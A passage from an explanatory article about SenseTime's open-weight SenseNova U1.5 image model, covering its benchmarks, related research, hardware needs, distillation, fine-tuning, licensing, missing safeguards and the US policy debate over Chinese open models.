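| Focusing on the relevant part of a picture | 51 | 52 |
| Finding a route | 40 | 28 |
| Average | 47.5 | 35.8 |

Most of U1's lead comes from the change-tracking task. The rival models in SenseTime's comparison all score between 20 and 26 on that task, about the same as guessing among four answers. U1 scores slightly lower than BAGEL on two of the four tasks.

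SenseTime ran U1 on the second half in a single process that mixed text and pictures, while the other models' scores come from a procedure that splits each task into separate steps. It's hard to tell whether this difference favours U1 or its rivals.

Uni-MMMU includes a similar set of puzzles in which a model can draw intermediate pictures:

| Uni-MMMU puzzle | U1, SFT version | BAGEL | Nano-Banana |
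|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw | 87.3 | 48.0 | 57.0 |
| Maze | 28.6 | 0.0 | 4.7 |
| Sliding puzzle | 0.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Geometry | 24.2 | 32.8 | 47.8 |
| Average | 35.0 | 20.5 | 27.4 |

U1 is far ahead on jigsaws and mazes but worse than both rivals at geometry. It solves no sliding puzzles, and the other models hardly do better. SenseTime scores each maze and sliding puzzle as a whole, so one wrong move means failure.

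The main problem with both tests is that they lack a control. To find out whether drawing helps U1 reason, SenseTime would have to test it on the same puzzles with and without drawing. The published tables only compare U1 with other models, which differ from it in size, data and general ability. U1 might identify the right jigsaw piece just as well without drawing.

Training on similar puzzles can also raise scores considerably. VBVR-Image, which was still a preview when SenseTime used it, tests how well models solve visual puzzles by generating images. U1's SFT version scored 68.8, ahead of Nano-Banana-2 at 62.3. But ThinkMorph, a smaller research model, went from 38.7 to 63.0 after training on the puzzle collection behind the test. A high score may therefore reflect relevant training more than a benefit from combining two skills.

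### What outside studies found

Research on other models supports one half of SenseTime's claim better than the other. *UMM-JEPA* (2026) reports in its overview of controlled studies that training in understanding helps generation, but more training in generation does not consistently improve understanding.

*UniG2U-Bench* (2026) compares each unified model with the vision-language model it was built from, a comparison missing from SenseTime's tables. On most tasks, adding generation made understanding worse. This happened even when developers had trained the models extensively on understanding at the same time, so simple forgetting is an unlikely explanation. The paper calls the loss an "alignment tax" and suggests that the two training goals interfere with each other.

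*Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) also found that models built only for understanding beat unified ones at comprehension. For generation, closed unified models beat generators that can't answer questions. The paper takes this as a sign that reasoning carries over to drawing, though closed models also tend to have more money and data, which could also explain the result. Some of the best performers had an especially wide gap between what they could understand and what they could draw, so high scores on both skills don't show that a model has integrated them.

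As of October 2026, it was still an open question whether image understanding and generation work together effectively when combined in one architecture. *What Generation Knows* (2026) concludes that they do not yet, and that little carries over from generation to understanding.

In U1, too, understanding seems to help drawing more than drawing helps understanding, though U1 may have avoided the tax. The generation branch learned to draw using the understanding branch's keys and values, so it almost unavoidably benefits from understanding. But the generation branch is inactive when U1 answers a question without drawing. Its skill can help understanding only if joint training improved the understanding branch, or if U1 draws a picture and then uses it as input.

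*Do Understanding and Generation Fight?* (Rao, 2026) offers a possible reason why the two skills often fail to reinforce each other. The paper examines how training changes the weights of Janus-Pro, which uses one language model for both. The changes for understanding were nearly at right angles to those for generation, so progress on one skill did almost nothing for the other. But the two sets of changes differed in size by a factor of 11 to 14, which Rao identified as the main source of interference.

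His experiments used at most 288 pairs of preferred and rejected examples. The result may not apply to U1, because Janus-Pro builds pictures from a fixed vocabulary of image codes, while U1 works on pixels and has separate weights for each branch.

The most favourable evidence comes from a group that includes members of the U1 team. *Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) acknowledges that a shared interface doesn't prove that understanding and generation help each other, and tests whether they do by training related tasks of both kinds together. Across its case studies, each skill helped the other when the tasks required the same knowledge or abilities. This is compatible with the less favourable studies, because learning to paint a sunset has little to do with reading a chart. If overlap is what matters, developers who want drawing to improve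 understanding would need to pair tasks that share skills or knowledge, and adding more pictures might do very little.

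## Running and fine-tuning the model

At two bytes per parameter, U1.5's weights take up about 35 gigabytes, slightly more than the 32 gigabytes of memory on an RTX 5090, a high-end gaming card from Nvidia. Users whose cards have too little memory can compress the weights or keep most of them off the card. An official add-on makes generating images about 12 times faster.

### Fitting the model on a graphics card

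The model also needs some working memory. When zerogpu-hacking generated 2,048-by-2,048-pixel images, memory use peaked at about 37 gigabytes, so a 40-gigabyte card should be just enough at that size. Two smaller cards can also share the model. In vLLM's recipe for U1, *SenseNova-U1*, peak use fell from 35.9 gigabytes on one H200 data-centre processor to 18.2 gigabytes on each of two.

A single graphics card with little memory can also run the model, because the layers run one after another and only one has to be in memory at a time. DiffSynth-Studio's documentation page, *SenseNova-U1*, lists a minimum of 4 gigabytes of graphics memory for U1.5 if the program keeps the weights on disk and loads each part as needed.

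Each drawing pass uses the 16.4 gigabytes of the generation branch, so a picture that takes 100 passes could require reading 1,640 gigabytes from the drive. A fast solid-state drive reading 5 gigabytes a second would need about five and a half minutes for that. The actual time depends on the drive and on how many layers the program can keep on the graphics card.

U1's code has a "low" mode that keeps the layers in main memory, which is faster than a disk, and swaps them onto the graphics card one by one. A "balanced" mode fetches the next layer while the card computes the current one. For graphics cards with 10 to 12 gigabytes of memory, the U1 model card recommends balanced mode with weights compressed to about 4 bits each.

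### Compressed and pruned copies

An outside developer offers three reduced copies of SenseNova U1.5 for ComfyUI:

| Copy of U1.5 | File size | Format of most weights |
|---|---|---|
| Pruned BF16 | 49.0 GB | 16 bits or more |
| Pruned FP8 | 17.6 GB | 8 bits, unevenly spaced levels |
| Pruned INT8 | 17.7 GB | 8 bits, evenly spaced levels |

The BF16 file is larger than the complete model would be at 16 bits per weight, so it presumably stores some weights in more than 16 bits. Anyone who wants full precision is probably better off with the original.

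FP8 and INT8 both use one byte per weight but round differently. Suppose the largest weight in a layer is 0.5. INT8 can then store only values about 0.004 apart, so it rounds 0.0437 to 0.0433 and 0.001 to zero. FP8's values are closer together near zero, so it stores 0.001 more accurately, as 0.00098, but it stores 0.0437 less accurately, as 0.0446. The INT8 copy also uses ConvRot, which mixes numbers in groups of 256 before rounding so that one unusually large value makes the others less inaccurate than it otherwise would.

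All three copies lack the layer that turns vectors into words, so they can generate and edit images but can't output text, including plans in think mode. Removing the layer saves only about 1.2 gigabytes. The 8-bit copies are smaller almost entirely because they use a shorter number format, and an unpruned FP8 version would need only about 19 gigabytes.

Another outside developer made versions of U1 in GGUF, a file format for compressed models, at roughly 3 to 8 bits per weight. At 4 bits, 17.5 billion parameters take up nearly 9 gigabytes, which is why SenseNova recommends also using balanced mode on a 10-gigabyte card.

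The developer of the lower-precision copies of U1.5 lists their file sizes but doesn't compare their image quality. Small text and faces are the best things to check, because U1.5 has trouble with them even at full precision.

### From 100 passes to 8

With the 8-step adapter, U1.5 needs eight passes through the network instead of the usual 100 (50 steps with two passes each). On zerogpu-hacking's hardware, where a pass takes about 0.6 seconds, eight passes should take just under 5 seconds.

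The adapter is a LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Instead of replacing a matrix of weights, W, it adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + B·A

If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains 16.8 million numbers. The adapter has a rank of 128, so B is 4,096 by 128 and A is 128 by 4,096, and together they contain about 1 million numbers. The adapter covers seven generation-branch matrices in each of the 42 layers. Its file is 815 megabytes, about 5% of the size of that branch. Because the original weights don't change, the same adapter works with the BF16, FP8 and INT8 copies.

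The technical report *SenseNova-U1* describes how SenseTime trained an 8-step version of U1. U1.5's adapter uses the same number of steps, guidance strength and timestep shift, so SenseTime probably trained it in a similar way.

The ordinary model can't simply take eight large steps, because that would move the picture a long way towards its blurry early predictions. SenseTime therefore used distribution matching distillation, in a version called DMD2, which trains a fast model to produce the same range of pictures as a slow one. It involves three models, all of which start as copies of U1:

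- The generator learns to draw in eight steps.
- The teacher stays frozen and represents the pictures U1 makes at full length.
- The fake model keeps learning to predict the pictures that the generator currently makes.

In each round, the generator makes a picture, and the program mixes noise into it. The teacher and the fake model each predict the clean picture from the noisy one. The program then adjusts the generator in the direction of the teacher's prediction minus the fake model's.

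Suppose for the prompt "a car", U1 draws red and blue cars equally often, while the generator draws red ones 80% of the time. Given a very noisy picture, the teacher predicts an even mixture of red and blue, and the fake model predicts a redder one. The correction is the difference between these predictions, so it pushes the generator towards blue. Once the generator also draws half its cars blue, the two predictions agree and the correction disappears. With the teacher alone, the correction would pull every picture towards the teacher's average and would not stop when the colours were balanced.

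In mathematical terms, as *LLaDA-Image* explains, DMD2 minimises the reverse KL divergence between the two models' pictures. This is the average, over the generator's pictures, of

log [p(generator) / p(teacher)]

where p is the probability that each model produces the picture.

The fake model has to keep up with the generator, or the corrections will apply to pictures the generator no longer makes. SenseTime updated the fake model five times for each generator update, at a fifth of the generator's learning rate. *Improved Distribution Matching Distillation for Fast Image Synthesis* (2024), the paper that introduced DMD2, found that updating the fake model only once per generator update made training unstable. Five updates worked better than a larger number, and better than one update at five times the generator's learning rate.

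The teacher used guidance at a strength of 4, so the generator learned to produce guided pictures directly. The adapter therefore needs only one pass per step.

Keeping three copies of a large model takes a lot of memory. LLaDA-Image's developers used a related method, TwinFlow, in which one network serves as either the generator or the fake model, depending on the sign of the time input. They updated it twice as the fake model for every update as the generator.

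### What the 8-step version gives up

In April, SenseNova judged that a preview of U1's 8-step version closely matched the base model's image quality in most cases. This was the developer's impression of an older model and doesn't measure U1.5, but the method and schedule suggest where to look for losses in image quality.

Fine detail is the most likely to lose quality when the model generates an image in eight steps. With a timestep shift of 3, the last step goes from t = 0.7 straight to the finished image. On the default schedule, the model covers the same range in about six steps and corrects its prediction at each one. Small print, distant faces and hands may suffer most.

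The pictures could also become less varied. The reverse KL divergence heavily penalises the generator for making pictures that the teacher would almost never make, but penalises it less for failing to cover everything the teacher can make. U1.5 already produces fairly similar pictures from the same prompt.

The user also can't lower the guidance strength to tone down strong colours, because the adapter has its guidance built in and runs at a fixed strength of 1.

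The developer of the pruned copies says the U1.5 adapter is only for generating images from text, and that users should edit with the base model. SenseTime trained for broader use with U1, whose distillation data also included editing and interleaved examples. The U1.5 adapter doesn't work with the July Preview.

Eight steps work well for trying out prompts. A user can then run the most promising prompt again with 50 steps, although the same seed may produce a different picture.

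### Measured speeds

These timings come from different programs and should not be read as a ranking of processors:

| Model | Hardware | Picture size in pixels | Time per step | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U1 | RTX 5090, several cards | 2,048 × 2,048 | 0.415 s | – |
| U1 | L40S, several cards | 2,048 × 2,048 | 0.443 s | – |
| U1 | H100 or H200, several processors | 2,048 × 2,048 | about 0.15 s | about 9 s |
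| U1 | One H200 | 1,536 × 2,720 | – | 32.1 s (50 steps and a plan) |
| U1 | Two H200s | 1,536 × 2,720 | – | 28.3 s (50 steps and a plan) |
| U1.5 | Partition of an RTX PRO 6000 | 2,048 × 2,048 | 1.19 s | 33.25 s (28 steps) |
| U1.5, compiled | Partition of an RTX PRO 6000 | 2,048 × 2,048 | 0.94 s | 26.42 s (28 steps) |

The first three rows are SenseTime's own figures. Its set-up, labelled "TP2+CFG2", appears to run the understanding branch on two processors that split each layer, and the generation branch on two that each handle one guidance pass. At 0.415 seconds a step, 50 steps take about 21 seconds. A single RTX 5090 would have to run both passes itself and would take roughly twice as long, if the weights fitted in its memory.

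The next two rows are from vLLM's recipe, which also had the model write a plan first. Adding a second H200 cut the time by only 12%, because the software still ran the two guidance passes one after the other and the processors had to exchange results. For U1, SenseTime's arrangement makes much better use of extra processors.

zerogpu-hacking's compiled version of U1.5 is faster because it combines many small operations. Large matrix multiplications take up about 57% of a layer's computing time, but another 29% goes to jobs such as rescaling and rearranging numbers, and the compiler merges many of these. Compiling takes 31 seconds and saves about 7 seconds per picture, so it pays off from the fifth picture. The ready-made package works only with one combination of processor type and software version.

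Compiling also changes the picture slightly. It altered 81% of the pixels, by an average of 3.3 levels out of 255, although the compiled layers' output was closer to a high-precision calculation than the original layers' output. Switching between two equally correct attention routines altered 73% of them. The composition and colours stayed the same, but fine foreground detail shifted. The same seed therefore gives an identical picture only on the same software and hardware.

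### Why SenseTime uses two engines

Although U1 is one network, SenseTime runs it with two programs. LightLLM handles the understanding branch, including reading images, writing text and coordinating requests. LightX2V generates the images.

Writing text and drawing pictures use the processor very differently. To write one token, the processor reads all the weights of the understanding branch but does only one token's worth of arithmetic with them, so it can handle a second user's token in the same read with little extra time. A drawing pass already sends 4,096 tokens through the weights, which keeps the processor busy, so adding a second picture roughly doubles the total time.

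LMSYS's *Full-Stack Performance Optimization of AR+DiT in SGL-Diffusion* (2026), from the organisation behind SGLang, measured this on GLM-Image, another model that generates tokens before it draws:

| Requests at once | Token stage | Drawing, 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.4 s | 12.2 s |
| 2 | 21.3 s | 25.6 s |

Handling two requests together added 4% to the time taken by the token stage and 110% to the time taken by the drawing stage. It makes sense to group requests in the token stage and draw pictures one at a time, which is easier with a separate program for each stage.

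SenseTime can run its two engines on separate groups of processors or have them share one group. It prefers separate groups for a public service, so it can see which engine is the bottleneck and add processors there. Sharing suits small installations, or services that generate far more images than text.

The engines pass the cached keys and values through shared memory. For a source photograph of 2,048 by 2,048 pixels, the cache is about 700 megabytes, which a modern computer can move in a fraction of a second. The split avoids the loss of information between components that SenseTime criticises in conventional systems, because the drawing engine receives the same keys and values it would have had in a single program.

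SenseTime also wrote its own attention routine for reading text and images together. Images need a wider attention range than text, so the routine processes tokens in blocks and applies the wider range only to blocks that contain image tokens. This keeps plain text fast. According to the U1 model card, the faster of two versions reads input 2.4 to 3.2 times as fast as the other on H100 and H200 processors.

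*vLLM-Omni* (2026), which presents vLLM's software for models with several kinds of input and output, argues in general for serving each stage of a model with its own engine. The software's recipe for U1 instead runs the whole model as a single stage, which is simpler to set up but doesn't group requests separately for each stage.

### ComfyUI, SGLang and Chinese chips

For most users, ComfyUI is the easiest way to run U1.5 at home. ComfyUI Wiki reported in August that version 0.3.0 of the official add-on runs the full release and can load the 8-step adapter. The developer of the pruned copies has a separate add-on, which accepts up to 64 reference pictures and can stream layers on 24-gigabyte cards. It needs its own sampling nodes because ComfyUI's standard sampling node doesn't handle the cached prompt. A workflow built for another image model therefore won't run unchanged.

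vLLM's *SenseNova-U1 Online Serving* shows how to run U1 as a service, with an optional accelerator called Cache-DiT, which reuses some results from earlier drawing steps. SGLang supports U1.5 and can process several requests together if they have the same picture size, number of steps and guidance settings. It handles requests in think mode one after another. Its trial on an Nvidia A800 consisted of one prompt run once without a warm-up, which confirms that the software works but says little about normal speed.

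SenseNova's standard installation uses CUDA, Nvidia's software for its own processors. Support for Chinese chips comes from elsewhere and varies in how well it is established:

- On Huawei's Ascend processors, SGLang has specific code for the SenseNova models. It combines several operations in attention and in the other parts of each layer, and falls back to ordinary code for inputs it can't handle. This is working support, but SGLang doesn't report how much time the combined operations save.
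- For Cambricon, another Chinese chipmaker, the evidence is an announcement about different models. SenseTime said it had adapted its Seko series, which generates visual content, and that LightX2V has a plug-in system for Chinese hardware. U1's drawing engine is LightX2V, so support for U1.5 is plausible, but the announcement doesn't cover it.

A company that plans to run U1.5 on either chip should therefore measure speed and compare pictures before buying hardware.

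### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning trains a model further on the user's own examples, such as a company's product photographs or an illustrator's drawings. DiffSynth-Studio provides scripts for training all of U1.5's weights or only an adapter, for both generating and editing images.

Training an adapter takes far less memory than training the whole generation branch. A common training method keeps about 16 bytes per trained parameter, for the weight, its gradient and some running averages. For these values alone, the whole branch would need about 131 gigabytes. An adapter the size of the 8-step one would need 6.5 gigabytes, plus memory for the frozen model. DiffSynth-Studio can save memory by compressing the frozen weights. It can also recompute intermediate results instead of storing them, but this makes training slower.

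DiffSynth-Studio recommends adapting only the generation branch. Each layer has seven suitable matrices there, four for attention and three for the processing that follows it. The user has to list them by name, and the naming is easy to get wrong because the adapter software, PEFT, selects every matrix whose name ends with the given text:

| Name the user enters | Changes understanding branch | Changes generation branch |
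|---|---|---|
| `q_proj` | yes | no |
| `q_proj_mot_gen` | no | yes |
| `gate_proj` | yes | yes |
| `mlp_mot_gen.gate_proj` | no | yes |

Fine-tuning with the usual list of language-model modules (`q_proj`, `gate_proj` and so on) would change the attention matrices of the understanding branch but not those of the generation branch. Training might still appear to work, because the pictures depend on both branches. But the model's answers to questions could get worse, and a training set containing only pictures would not prevent this.

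DiffSynth-Studio's advice to start from the SFT version, from before the expert stage, makes most sense for a large dataset or a new kind of task. That version was last trained by learning from examples, as in fine-tuning, while long training of the final model could undo some of what it learned from the experts. For a small change of style, the final model may be the better choice, because a light adapter should leave most of its lettering and composition skills intact. The 8-step adapter also requires the final model. DiffSynth-Studio has no script for training the 8-step version itself, so anyone who combines a style adapter with the 8-step adapter should check that the style still appears in images made in eight steps.

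Other groups have already trained the older model, U1, further. VBVR-Pro's *VBVR Pro SenseNova U1* lists a version from a visual reasoning project. The group released it as a complete model, but for FLUX.2-dev and Qwen-Image-Edit it also offers adapters, which are much smaller downloads.

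## What the open release contains and what it leaves out

"Open-weight" describes U1.5 better than "open source", SenseTime's term for its U series. Anyone may download the model, change it and sell the result, but SenseTime has not released the training data, so outsiders can't rebuild the model or check what it was trained on.

### The files

| Part | Published? |
|---|---|
| Final weights | Yes |
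| SFT weights, from before the expert stage | Yes |
| 8-step adapter | Yes |
| Code for running the model | Yes |
| Prompt-enhancement recipes | Yes |
| Pre-training launcher and configuration files | Yes, with the July Preview |
| Technical report on U1.5 | Yes, in September |
| Training data | Not listed |
| The four expert models | Not listed |
| Code for reinforcement learning and distillation | Not listed |

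SenseNova's model card lists the two sets of weights and links to the code and the recipes. The adapter has its own download page. The launcher starts a training run with the settings in the configuration files. ComfyUI Wiki reported the launcher and these files when the Preview came out, so the settings may differ from those used for the full release. Anyone who wants to repeat the full release's training should first compare them with the September report.

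SenseTime keeps the code for U1 and U1.5 in one repository, which is also the address IT之家 gives for U1.6. The U1.5 model card links to a separate branch of that repository. Users who need stable results may want to note which branch and version they installed.

### What the licence permits

SenseTime released U1.5 under the Apache 2.0 licence, as it did U1. TestingCatalog's *SenseTime releases SenseNova U1 models on HuggingFace* (2026) notes that this licence allows commercial use and lets users run the model on their own machines. A design studio could fine-tune U1.5 on its own drawings, sell access to the result and keep the new weights private.

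Anyone who passes on a copy of the model must include the licence, keep the existing copyright notices and mark the files they changed. The licence also gives users rights to contributors' patents that cover the work, but a user who sues claiming that the model infringes a patent loses those rights. It grants no right to use SenseTime's trademarks and provides no warranty.

SenseTime can't revoke the Apache 2.0 licence from users who comply with it, although it can choose different terms for later models. It also can't waive other people's rights, so the licence doesn't resolve a photographer's objection to the use of her pictures in training, or a man's objection to a fake picture of himself.

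SenseTime releases some of its other models on stricter terms. LibreYOLO, a software library that supports SenseNova-Vision, lists that model's weights under a non-commercial licence. However, SenseNova's page on the download site Hugging Face lists a dataset called SenseNova-Vision-Corpus-50M, while the U1.5 card links to no training data.

### What is missing

The training data is the largest omission. *SenseNova-U1* gives the proportions of different kinds of pictures in U1's data, but an outsider can't tell from these whether the data includes a particular artist's work or, by accident, pictures from the benchmarks.

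SenseTime likely has no right to redistribute pictures it collected from the web, which would be one obstacle to publishing the data. It could still publish a list of the pictures' web addresses.

Computing power is probably a smaller obstacle to rebuilding the model. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. For U1, with 8.2 billion parameters per branch and 3.45 trillion tokens, that is about 1.7 × 10²³ operations. One H100 processor running at 40% of its peak speed would need roughly 120,000 hours, and a thousand would need five days. This estimate leaves out attention, failed runs and reinforcement learning, and U1.5 trained for longer and on larger images than U1, but a big company could afford several times as much computing.

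The scoring programs are much easier to replace than the four experts, because SenseTime scored U1's pictures with existing programs and *SenseNova-U1* gives the formulas that combine their scores. An outsider would still need to write new prompts.

Documentation was also limited at first. The model card cites only the U1 report and the NEO-unify post, neither of which describes U1.5's finished decoder or its experts. The September report provides most of the missing detail.

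The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) defines a fully open-source model as one released with its code, training data and weights. SenseTime released U1.5's weights and some of its training code, but not its training data, so by this definition U1.5 is an open-weight model with some training code. SenseTime's phrase "fully open-sources", from its April announcement of U1, is an overstatement. Scientific American makes the same point about the Chinese government's praise of "open source" AI.

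### Few visible safeguards

U1.5's model card mentions no safety tests, content filters, watermarks or limits on use. It lists technical weaknesses but no risks of misuse. SenseTime may have run safety tests without publishing them.

The sample commands on the model card load the weights, take a prompt or a source picture, and save the result. They include no option for screening requests or marking pictures as AI-made. SenseTime's script might do either by default, but anyone could delete that code, and it wouldn't affect people who use DiffSynth-Studio or SGLang, which load the same weights with their own code.

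Interfaze, which sells a rival AI service, lists U1.5 as having no "guardrail controls". This is consistent with the model card, but Interfaze's comparison isn't very reliable, since it also lists U1.5 as unable to read text in images.

Safeguards built into the weights would be the hardest to remove. For example, a model trained without sexual pictures will be worse at making them, at least until someone fine-tunes it. *SenseNova-U1* describes content and safety filtering for the image-understanding data. It describes no separate safety step for the pictures used to train U1 to generate and edit images, though the filters for technical faults and quality may have caught some harmful ones. U1 is also only a rough guide to U1.5, because SenseTime trained U1.5's generation branch from scratch on a larger collection.

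U1 was tested on one benchmark with a safety component, Claw-Eval, which measures whether a model carries out tasks with software tools completely, safely and robustly. U1 scored 58.9, against 65.4 for Qwen3.5-9B. The score doesn't indicate what pictures the model will make.

The lack of safeguards matters more for U1.5 than for a model that only generates images from text, because SenseTime trained it to keep a person recognisable. About 15% of U1's main editing data showed people, and the edits included portrait changes and "identity transfer". This ability lets a wedding photographer change a background without changing the bride, but it also lets people put a classmate or a politician into a scene that never happened. One photograph may be enough, with no fine-tuning.

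SenseTime can screen requests on SenseNova-Studio, its online playground, but not requests to downloaded copies of the model. A company that builds a public service on U1.5 should therefore add its own checks on prompts and finished pictures, and a way to mark the pictures as AI-made.

### Sanctions and SenseTime's reasons for openness

In October 2019 the US Commerce Department put SenseTime on its Entity List, accusing it of a role in the surveillance of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. Since then, American suppliers have needed a licence to sell it US technology. In December 2021 the Treasury barred Americans from investing in the company. SenseTime rejects the accusations. Neither measure was designed to stop Americans from downloading a free model.

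Hong's *Sensetime wages all-out push with low-cost AI strategy* describes how the company is trying to compete by emphasising low running costs and business customers instead of racing to build the largest and most expensive models. A model of U1.5's size suits that plan.

SenseTime explained in its April announcement that it wants to strengthen its open-source ecosystem and get feedback from developers and researchers to help shape later models. It has already benefited somewhat, because outside developers have compressed U1.5, made it faster and connected it to other programs. A commentator likewise told DW that openness gets the world's AI developers to test and improve Chinese labs' models.

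Openness also offers some protection against sanctions. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told Egypt Independent that if the US sanctioned a Chinese developer, others could still use products based on its open models. The US has already sanctioned SenseTime, but a foreign company can build on U1.5 without signing a contract with SenseTime or paying it.

The free model probably also works as advertising. SenseTime added U1.6 to its office assistant, its camera app and a paid access plan on the day it released the free model's weights.

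Chinese policy on open models could still change. Xi Jinping called for open source and sharing at the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference, but Business Standard's *Zhipu founder backs open-source AI as global security debate intensifies* mentions a Reuters report that Beijing was considering limits on overseas access to some of the most advanced open models. Such limits would not affect existing copies of U1.5 but might affect its successors, although a small image model is an unlikely first target.

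### The dispute in Washington

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The report recommends banning these models from government systems and federal contract work, and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*.

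The recommendations are not law. In April, the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) gave DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and MiniMax as examples, but not SenseTime. A ban on Chinese-developed models would still cover U1.5. The wording would determine whether it also covered an American company's fine-tuned version.

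Part of the security argument concerns data. Jones (2026) reported in *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* that lawmakers worry about American companies sharing large amounts of information with AI companies in China. This worry is reasonable for SenseNova-Studio, whose users upload their pictures to SenseTime's service, but much weaker for a copy on the user's own computer, which can run without an internet connection. The Lowy Institute's *The quiet rise of Chinese AI inside Western companies* reports that Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen in its customer service and that Airbnb's chief executive has said Chinese companies get no access to its data.

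Moolenaar also told Jones that Chinese models are influenced by state censorship and introduce hidden vulnerabilities. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, finds the November report vague on this point. The report warns that ordinary security tests may miss problems in Chinese models, and Uren replies that this is presumably true of any AI system.

SenseNova distributes U1.5's weights in the safetensors format, which stores numbers and can't run a program by itself, but the software around the weights can. For example, VBVR-Pro's version of U1 only loads if the user allows custom code from the download to run, and its page advises reading that code first.

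DoorDash told the committees that it accepts only secure file formats, compares model files with cryptographic fingerprints and treats all model output as untrusted. Users of U1.5 can do the same, and the developer of the pruned copies publishes a fingerprint for each file. Comparing fingerprints catches a damaged or altered download, but not a bias or hidden behaviour that the model learned in training. Such a flaw can do little damage when the model draws posters for a person to check, but it would matter much more when U1.5 reads documents or uses software tools.

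The broader concern is dependence on Chinese AI. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that widespread use of it gives the Chinese Communist Party leverage over other countries even if Beijing takes no action. Open weights reduce this risk but don't remove it. If SenseTime stopped publishing new versions, a company could keep using its copy of U1.5, but it would have to maintain that copy itself or switch to another model.

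The chairs accept that companies have practical reasons for choosing Chinese models. In a July letter to DoorDash, published by the House Homeland Security Committee, they listed competitive capabilities, lower costs, more customisation and less reliance on a few proprietary suppliers. Uren cites data from OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to different AI models. In August, 60% of American usage there went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The November report found that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token.

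That price comparison covers models that companies use over the internet. The report didn't calculate the cost of running a model on private hardware, so it doesn't show how much a company would save with U1.5. The argument about flexibility applies more directly. Airbnb told the committees that proprietary models offered "limited flexibility", whereas U1.5's users can train an adapter on their own pictures or change the model in any other way.

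Uren thinks the best response is for the US to support its own open-weight models, which the November report also recommends. US open models are far behind in image generation. Several of U1.5's strongest open rivals are also Chinese, including Alibaba's Qwen-Image and Tencent's WeLM-Image, so a buyer who rules out Chinese models loses many of the best open image generators.
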